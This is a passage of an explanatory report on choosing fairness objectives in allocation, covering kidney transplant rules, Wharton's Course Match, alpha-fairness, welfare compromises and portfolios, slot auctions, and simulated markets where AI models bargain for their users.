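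The kidney allocation system combines several ideas of fairness. Matching the best kidneys to patients with the longest life expectancy is utilitarian. Giving extra priority to patients who can accept very few kidneys is closer to the egalitarian rule, because it helps those whose chances are worst. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis helps people who joined the list late, often because they had poor access to specialists.

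Before the change, Ajay Israni and co-authors simulated its effects. In the simulation, the median expected life of a transplanted kidney rose from 8.82 years to 9.07, while transplants fell by 4.1% among patients aged 50 to 64 and by 2.7% among those aged 65 and over. The gain from the utilitarian element was therefore fairly small, as was the loss to older patients.

Darren Stewart and co-authors compared the year before the change with the year after. Transplants between donors and recipients more than 30 years apart in age fell by 23%. Transplants rose sharply among hard-to-match patients and those who had spent at least ten years on dialysis, then tapered off, which suggests that the new rule had first cleared a backlog. But kidneys travelled further, and more of them were slow to start working. The share still working after six months did not change significantly.

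Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, whose bounds on the price of fairness appeared earlier, also studied the kidney rules. They kept the criteria of a points system that the network had proposed, along with its limits on how transplants could shift between groups. Changing only the points increased the simulated gain in years of life by 8%. Relaxing some of the limits raised the gain by as much as 30%. So part of the apparent loss from fairness came from poorly chosen points, and a regulator could recover that part without taking anything from the protected groups.

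### Course seats at Wharton

Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has about 1,700 MBA students and offers up to 350 courses a semester. Popular courses fill up, and students need a timetable that works as a whole. The school used to run an auction in which students bid points for individual courses.

In 2013 the Wharton School switched to Course Match, a market in which students have almost equal budgets. Students report how much they value each course, and can say that two courses are worth more or less together than separately. A computer then looks for prices at which every student gets the best timetable within their budget and no course is overfilled.

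Exactly equal budgets can fail when goods are indivisible, as they did for the couple who both wanted the house. The economist Eric Budish, who developed the theory behind Course Match, made the budgets slightly unequal and allowed small differences between the number of seats assigned and the number available. When two students with different budgets want the last seat, the price can be set so that only one of them can buy it. Budish proved that the resulting timetables satisfy EF1. Wharton's version then adjusts the prices so that no course has more students than seats.

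The method relies on students describing their preferences accurately, which is hard with so many possible timetables. Budish and Judd Kessler tested whether students could do this before the school made its decision. In a laboratory, 132 Wharton students reported their real preferences over real courses. Budish and Kessler calculated timetables under both the old auction and the new market, and asked the students to compare them.

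The new market produced less envy and timetables that students liked better overall, even though mistakes in reporting their preferences clearly reduced the benefits. The school adopted the new market because of these results. In later surveys, students were considerably more satisfied than under the auction and thought the new system was fairer. The surveys covered different groups of students in different years, so they are weaker evidence than the laboratory comparison, in which the same people judged both systems.

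Course Match also takes a lot of computing, because it has to find the best timetable each student can afford every time it tries a new set of prices. A single run solves billions of these problems. An administrator at a smaller school could reasonably prefer to let students take turns choosing courses, which also guarantees EF1 if their preferences are additive but can leave them with worse timetables.

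### Why a rule survives

A rule's survival shows that it is workable, not that people consider it fair. Proportional fairness may have succeeded in mobile networks largely because it is simple to calculate, with one division per phone. Customers have never been able to compare it with an alternative. TCP spread partly because it needed no help from the network, and BBR spread because Google controls both its servers and much of the software that people use.

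Power and law affected the other rules. Airlines, unlike their passengers, could obstruct a schedule that hurt them. Age discrimination law counted against one of the kidney proposals, which might have survived under different laws. If the egalitarian rule seems to do well in air traffic, that may be because each airline wants a guarantee for its own flights, not because it cares about whoever is worst off.

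Field evidence reveals problems that the theory leaves out. The usual models take the list of participants as given, but internet users can open multiple connections. The models also assume that the regulator can collect information, but airlines once had a reason to hide cancellations. The new kidney system started with a backlog of patients whom the old rule had served badly, so its first-year results were not typical of later years.

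It is much harder to learn from these systems which notion of fairness people would choose, because most have used one rule at a time, and when the rule changed, other things often changed with it. Wharton came closest to an unbiased test because the same students compared the results of two rules before the school or the students had committed to the new one.

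## Methods and simulations for choosing the objective

Wharton had participants compare two rules before adopting one, but few regulators can do this, so most have to compare rules by calculation or simulation. Alpha-fairness helps because it is a family of welfare functions that includes the utilitarian, proportionally fair and egalitarian rules, and changing one parameter moves between them.

### One scale for three rules

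For any number *α* of 0 or more, except 1, the alpha-fair rule maximises

*u*₁^(1 − *α*)/(1 − *α*) + … + *uₙ*^(1 − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

When *α* is 1, α-fairness maximises ln *u*₁ + … + ln *uₙ*. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, credit early work on this family of objectives to Atkinson, who in 1970 turned a measure of people's aversion to risk into a measure of aversion to inequality.

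A small gain for person *i* raises the total at the rate 1/*uᵢ^α*. If one person has 50 points and another has 100, a small gain for the first counts 2^*α* times as much as an equal gain for the second. The two gains count equally at *α* = 0, while the first counts twice as much at 1, four times as much at 2 and about 1,000 times as much at 10.

- **At *α* = 0**, the formula is the plain sum of utilities, so the rule is utilitarian.
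- **At *α* = 1**, a gain of 1% counts the same whoever receives it. The rule maximises the sum of logarithms, which is proportional fairness on convex problems.
- **As *α* goes to infinity**, the lowest utility dominates. Above 1, maximising the formula means minimising the sum of 1/*uᵢ*^(*α* − 1), and for large *α* the worst-off person's term dwarfs the others. The rule approaches the egalitarian one.

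On the main stretch of Ann and Ben's frontier, Ann gains 60 points for every 90 that Ben loses. The alpha-fair allocation balances the two:

60/(Ann's utility)*^α* = 90/(Ben's utility)*^α*.

Ben's utility is therefore 1.5^(1/*α*) times Ann's. At *α* = 2 this ratio is about 1.22, so 90(1 − *t*) = 1.22(40 + 60*t*), which gives *t* ≈ 0.25.

| *α* | Ann's share of X (*t*) | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
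|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 55 | 67 | 122 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 58 | 63 | 121 |
| Infinity | 0.33 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Up to *α* = 1/2, the extra weight on Ann's points is too small to justify taking 90 from Ben to give her 60. The choice of units affects the allocation at every value of *α* except 1. For example, when *α* is 2, doubling Ben's numbers raises Ann's share of X from 0.25 to 0.39.

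An alpha-fair rule depends only on what people get from their own bundles, so envy-freeness is not a point on this scale. For example, giving Ann 40% of X is envy-free, but no value of *α* selects it. A regulator who wants to rule out envy has to add envy-freeness as a constraint and maximise welfare among the envy-free allocations. For Ann and Ben, the utilitarian rule with this constraint gives Ann a sixth of X, the same as proportional fairness.

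The constraint can also change the egalitarian allocation. In the earlier example with Kim, Leo and Mia, the egalitarian rule gave all three 44.4 points, but Kim envied Leo. The envy-free allocation that is best for the worst-off splits X equally between Kim and Leo, and gives Leo a sixth of Y and Mia the rest of Y. Kim then has 50 points and the other two have 41.7 each, so the worst-off get about 3 points less than under the egalitarian rule. With indivisible goods there may be no envy-free allocation, and the regulator would have to settle for EF1.

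### Picking a value of alpha

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing *α* by looking at the worst that can happen on each side. They extend the price-of-fairness bounds to the whole scale and add a mirror image, the "price of efficiency", which is the share of the highest possible minimum utility that the worst-off person loses. If the set of feasible utilities is convex and everyone's maximum is the same, their formulas give these bounds for four participants:

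| *α* | Largest loss of total utility | Largest loss for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| Infinity | 36% | 0% |

A regulator could set a limit on either loss. Keeping the worst-off person's loss to around 20% requires an *α* of about 3. For a 20% loss of total utility, Bertsimas and colleagues read a value of about 1 off their chart, but their formula gives a loss of 25% at 1 and 20% at about 0.6. The regulator could also make the two losses roughly equal by setting *α* near 2. Raising *α* above 2 can reduce total utility only a little further, so Bertsimas and colleagues think a regulator who wants to do that might as well adopt the egalitarian rule.

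This makes the choice easier to discuss, but it's still a value judgement. The mathematics doesn't imply that losing 30% of the total is as bad as losing 30% of the minimum.

A simulation tested the method on air traffic, using records of real days with severe weather. It covered four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day, and only the objective changed between runs. An airline's utility was the delay it saved compared with ration by schedule, the rule that keeps flights in their original order. The utilitarian schedule cut total delay by roughly 10%, but some airlines saved nothing. The egalitarian schedule gave all four almost the same saving, with a relatively small loss in total savings.

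A regulator could use simulations like this to choose *α* directly. Bertsimas and colleagues advise against it because the airlines would argue over which days to include, whereas worst-case bounds don't depend on the data. That helps in a dispute, but the bounds may describe a market very different from the regulator's, and here they would have exaggerated the efficiency lost to equality. It might be better to agree on the test days before anyone has seen the results.

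### One allocation for several objectives

Another approach is to look for an allocation that does fairly well on all the objectives instead of picking one. If the problem is convex, the regulator can average the utilitarian, proportionally fair and egalitarian allocations. Everyone then gets at least a third of what they would have had under each rule, so the total, the minimum and the geometric mean are each at least a third of their highest possible values.

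For Ann and Ben, the average gives Ann a sixth of X, which is again the proportionally fair allocation. But averaging can be wasteful. Suppose two farms share canal water and well water. The first values each supply at 50, and the second values the canal water at 60 and the well water at 150.

| Allocation | First farm gets | First farm's utility | Second farm's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Nothing | 0 | 210 |
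| Proportionally fair | The canal | 50 | 150 |
| Egalitarian | The canal and half the well | 75 | 75 |
| Average of the three | 2/3 of the canal, 1/6 of the well | 41.7 | 145 |

Starting from the average allocation, the first farm could swap its sixth of the well for another sixth of the canal from the second farm. The first farm would be no worse off, and the second would gain 15 points. A regulator who averages allocations should therefore let people trade afterwards, or look for an improvement that hurts nobody.

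Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2009), in *Fair welfare maximization*, directly find the allocation that best compromises between different welfare functions. They consider every function that treats people alike, rises with each person's utility, never favours inequality (technically, is concave) and is zero when everyone has nothing. For each function, they calculate the fraction of the maximum welfare that an allocation achieves, and they judge the allocation by the lowest of these fractions. They prove that, for *n* people, it's enough to check *n* of the infinitely many functions: the lowest utility, the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the sum of all *n*.

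For Ann and Ben, only the minimum and the sum need checking. Their highest possible values are 60 and 130, so the best compromise satisfies

(40 + 60*t*)/60 = (130 − 30*t*)/130, which gives *t* = 13/48.

Ann gets about 56 points and Ben about 66. This allocation achieves at least 93.75% of the maximum on every welfare function in the class, so whichever function is chosen, the allocation loses at most about 6% of the welfare that function measures.

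The compromise is harder to defend when people differ more. At the research centre described earlier, ten specialists each get 10 points per time slot on their own machine, and 90 flexible researchers each get 1 point from any slot. If people can share slots, the best compromise gives each specialist about 48 points and each flexible researcher about 0.6. That is 53% of the highest total and 53% of the highest minimum, so a utilitarian and an egalitarian could each object to losing nearly half of what they care about. Proportional fairness keeps 19% of the total and 91% of the minimum.

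Goel and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for convex problems. It weakens only logarithmically as the ratio of the highest possible average utility to the highest possible minimum utility grows. But the method requires utilities that are comparable between people. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor would not change the compromise, but doubling only Ben's would.

### A short list of options

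A regulator can prepare a few allocations if no single one is good enough. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, call a set of solutions a portfolio if, for every objective under consideration, at least one solution in the set is within a given factor of the best possible result.

The number of solutions a portfolio needs depends on the problem. One example divides identical jobs among workers with different speeds, with objectives that range from the total workload to the heaviest individual workload. In the worst case, any single division is worse than the optimum on some objective by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of workers. A portfolio can stay within a factor of just over 4 of the optimum on all objectives called ordered norms, which give the most weight to the heaviest loads. The number of divisions it needs grows only with the logarithm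 of the number of workers.

If people instead care about when their job is finished, a single schedule can come within a factor of 4 of the best possible result on every such objective, although the fast algorithm for finding one guarantees only a factor of 8. A regulator should therefore check whether a single compromise exists before asking anyone to choose from a list.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, built portfolios of policies that cover the whole range from utilitarian to egalitarian welfare. Their method starts by finding the best policy near the egalitarian end. It keeps that policy for as much of the range as the policy performs well enough, then finds a new one for the next part. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers automated voice messages about health. Health workers can phone only some of the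 mothers each week, and the policy determines whom they call. Another test simulated relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster.

| Policies in the portfolio | Health calls | Disaster relief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of the highest welfare that the portfolio achieves at the worst point in the range. One policy was nearly enough for the health calls, while disaster relief needed two to reach 90%. In both cases, the highest welfare came from a fixed collection of policies that the researchers had already trained, so comparing the portfolio with a better policy outside the collection would lower these figures.

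The main weakness of a portfolio is that somebody still has to choose from it. It can also narrow an argument about equality and efficiency without settling which group should benefit. Welfare functions that treat people alike score (50, 75) and (75, 50) the same, though Ann and Ben would rank them differently. In the health example, Kim and colleagues show three policies that affect mothers of different ages and levels of education quite differently.

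### Voting and learning from past decisions

A regulator can also let the people affected make part of the choice. The best-known example is WeBuildAI, a method that Min Kyung Lee and co-authors developed with a food charity in Pittsburgh and published in 2019. The charity had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their priorities, for instance by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, the models ranked the recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings.

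The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose 60 people with Ann's values and 40 with Ben's vote on the three rules, with 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. If they all vote for their own benefit, the egalitarian rule gets 120 points, proportional fairness gets 100 and the utilitarian rule gets 80. With 40 Anns and 60 Bens, the order reverses. The result depends on which group is larger, so it doesn't show which rule is fairer. The participants in Pittsburgh were judging how to distribute food to others, which reduces this problem, though the recipient organisations still had an interest in the outcome. The regulator also has to decide who gets a vote and how much each vote counts.

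Past decisions can also help in choosing *α*. If a regulator once chose utilities of (60, 60) over (50, 75), the choice fits an *α* of 2 or more, because the two options score the same at 2 and higher values favor (60, 60). Further decisions would narrow the range. In 2024 Kanad Pardeshi and co-authors showed that an algorithm can learn a welfare function of this kind from a manageable number of such comparisons, even if some are noisy.

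A function learned from past decisions makes new decisions consistent with them, which is useful if the past decisions were good. But it would also encode the results of political pressure as if they were moral principles. A function learned from American air traffic decisions would give great weight to treating flights equally and little to passengers, partly because airlines, unlike passengers, could obstruct a schedule.

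### An airport auction with different goals

Simulations can show how much the choice of objective affects the outcome when everything else stays the same. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) simulates an auction of four take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport. It models the bidders on JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country, and estimates their values for the slots from data on fares, routes and aircraft. A neural network learns to allocate the slots and set payments to maximise either the airlines' total value before payments, which the paper calls welfare, or the seller's revenue.

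The network also had a target for equality, measured by the Jain index of the airlines' utilities after payment:

(*u*₁ + … + *uₙ*)²/(*n*(*u*₁² + … + *uₙ*²)).

With four airlines, the index is 0.25 if one of them gets all the benefit and 1 if they all benefit equally.

| Equality target | Welfare, when welfare is the goal | Revenue, when revenue is the goal | What the airlines keep, when revenue is the goal |
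|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $813,929 | $396,103 | $27,610 |
| 0.50 | $779,292 | $382,777 | $7 |
| 0.75 | $720,709 | $380,960 | $514 |
| 0.875 | $692,753 | $379,054 | $259 |

Raising the target from 0.25 to 0.875 reduced welfare by 14.9% when the objective was welfare, but reduced revenue by only 4.3% when the objective was revenue. The revenue loss was smaller because the seller was already taking almost all the value and made the airlines equal by leaving them next to nothing, as the last column shows. At the strictest target, the four airlines together kept $259 from slots worth about $379,000 to them. Pham and colleagues warn against maximising revenue without protecting the bidders' share.

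The Jain index can't detect this, because utilities of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100, 100) both score 1. The egalitarian rule and proportional fairness would both rank the second higher. The index also doesn't measure envy, because it doesn't account for how much one airline would value another's slots.

The results for welfare are more informative. A target of 0.5 reduced welfare by only about 4%, so most of the loss came from the stricter targets. A regulator could get a good deal of equality for a small loss of welfare, then decide whether more equality justifies a larger loss. But the exact figures depend on the estimated values. Changing the airlines' preferences for particular times of day by 25% changed welfare by about 25%.

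### Markets where AI agents trade

The best rule can also change while the objective stays the same. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies two parties who each pick an AI model to act for them. The models bargain over a sum of money, negotiate the price of an item, or play a seller who tries to persuade a buyer that a product is good. A regulator aiming for either fairness or efficiency chooses the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds they have. The payoffs come from about 80,000 recorded games between 13 models.

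Their fairness measures differ from all three notions in this report:

- **In bargaining**, if one party gets a share *p* of the money, fairness is 1 − 4(*p* − 1/2)². A 60–40 split scores 0.96. The money loses value with each round of delay, but the score ignores this, so an equal split of the little that remains scores a perfect 1. The egalitarian rule and proportional fairness would both prefer an immediate 60–40 split.
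- **In negotiation**, fairness depends on how close the price is to the midpoint between the buyer's and the seller's values. If they fail to trade, the score is 1, even when both would have gained from trading.
- **In persuasion**, fairness is the proportion of bad products that the buyer turns down. This is a form of consumer protection, and doesn't compare the two parties at all.

Shapira and colleagues then made one more model available and worked out which rules the regulator would choose. In more than 50,000 such comparisons for each type of game and objective, the old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases. New models often improved the outcome for a regulator who cared about efficiency, but frequently worsened it for one who cared about fairness.

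A new model can have this effect even if nobody uses it. In one example, the two parties start with payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50 and a fairness score of 1. A new model then becomes available. Under the existing rules, the first party would use it, and the score would fall to 0.976. The regulator switches to other rules with a score of 0.99, under which neither party uses the new model. The first party's payoff still rises to 0.52, while the second's falls to 0.46, so the first party gains just because it could have used the model. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

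Letting the regulator ban a model did not solve the problem. In bargaining with fairness as the goal, this effect accounted for 25% of the cases in which one party gained and the other lost, and for 41% when the regulator could also ban one model.

The 13 models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026, and no real market was involved, so the percentages may be quite different today. But the mechanism does not depend on how capable the models are. Whenever new options change what participants could do under the current rules, a regulator who keeps the same objective may need different rules.

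Researchers also use "fairness" to mean things other than these three notions. *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated electricity market in which a language model scores each hour's trades between households. The model gives high scores when households buy little from the grid, sellers sell similar amounts and prices are close together. A market could do well on all three criteria while its poorest household struggled to pay for electricity. A regulator should therefore check which formula a simulation uses for fairness before relying on its results.

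### Does the regulator have to choose?

Sometimes the regulator need not choose between two notions because one rule satisfies both. For example, a proportionally fair allocation is also envy-free when goods are divisible and utilities are additive, and leximin agrees with maximum Nash welfare when every good is worth either 1 or 0 to each person.

In other cases, fairness does not reduce total utility. Bertsimas and colleagues mention a class of problems in which every Pareto-optimal allocation has the same total utility. The simplest example is a single network link. If its capacity is 10, the users' rates add up to 10 unless some capacity is wasted. A regulator who cares only about the total and the minimum rate can then choose equal rates, which maximize both.

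When the notions conflict, the difference may be small. If one allocation achieves 94% of the maximum on every reasonable welfare function, errors in the estimated utilities may well matter more than the choice of function.

But even in the simplest case, choosing the objective requires a judgement. Ann and Ben's proportionally fair and egalitarian allocations are both Pareto optimal and envy-free, and no further calculation can determine whether 10 points for Ann matter more than 15 for Ben.

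The methods in this section still require that judgement, but at a different step. Averaging gives equal weight to three rules that someone had to choose, a vote depends on who can take part, and a learned function depends on whose decisions it learned from. Refusing to name an objective doesn't avoid the judgement either, because, as Goel and colleagues point out, every Pareto-optimal allocation maximises some welfare function. A regulator who picks an efficient allocation by instinct therefore still acts as if some people's gains counted for more than others', without saying how much more.

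### What to publish

The regulator should publish enough for people to see what the choice of objective sacrificed and who lost out. It could publish the whole efficient frontier. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) computes the best policy for each possible weight on fairness, so that people can see how much of one goal they would have to give up for more of the other. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) also treats the frontier as a set of options from which a planner chooses according to stakeholders' priorities.

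Kim and colleagues object that a frontier is usually large and that its points don't correspond to any particular idea of welfare, which leaves people without guidance. This seems right for a public consultation. Most people would find it easier to compare three or four named rules and see how each would affect every group. Experts could still have the full frontier in an appendix.

For Ann and Ben, the regulator could publish the table of alpha-fair allocations and explain why it chose proportional fairness. The egalitarian rule would have given Ann 10 more points and Ben 15 fewer, which the regulator decided was too much to ask of Ben. If Ann disagrees, she can see exactly which judgment she is disputing.

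The statement should also cover who counts as a participant, what unit measures utility, and what counts as zero. These decisions come before the choice of rule and can matter as much as *α*. If the regulator gives some people more weight than others, it should publish the weights and its reasons. Companies may object to the publication of their individual values, and people in the treasure experiment accepted their shares less readily when they could see what others gained. Publishing results by group would protect confidential information while still showing which groups do well and which do badly.

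Finally, the regulator should say when it will run the comparison again. A fixed date protects participants from constant changes, but a major new technology or competitor may justify an earlier review. After each review, the regulator should report whether the objective has changed or only the rule that best serves it, because a new objective needs a new argument about fairness, whereas new calculations are enough to justify a new rule.
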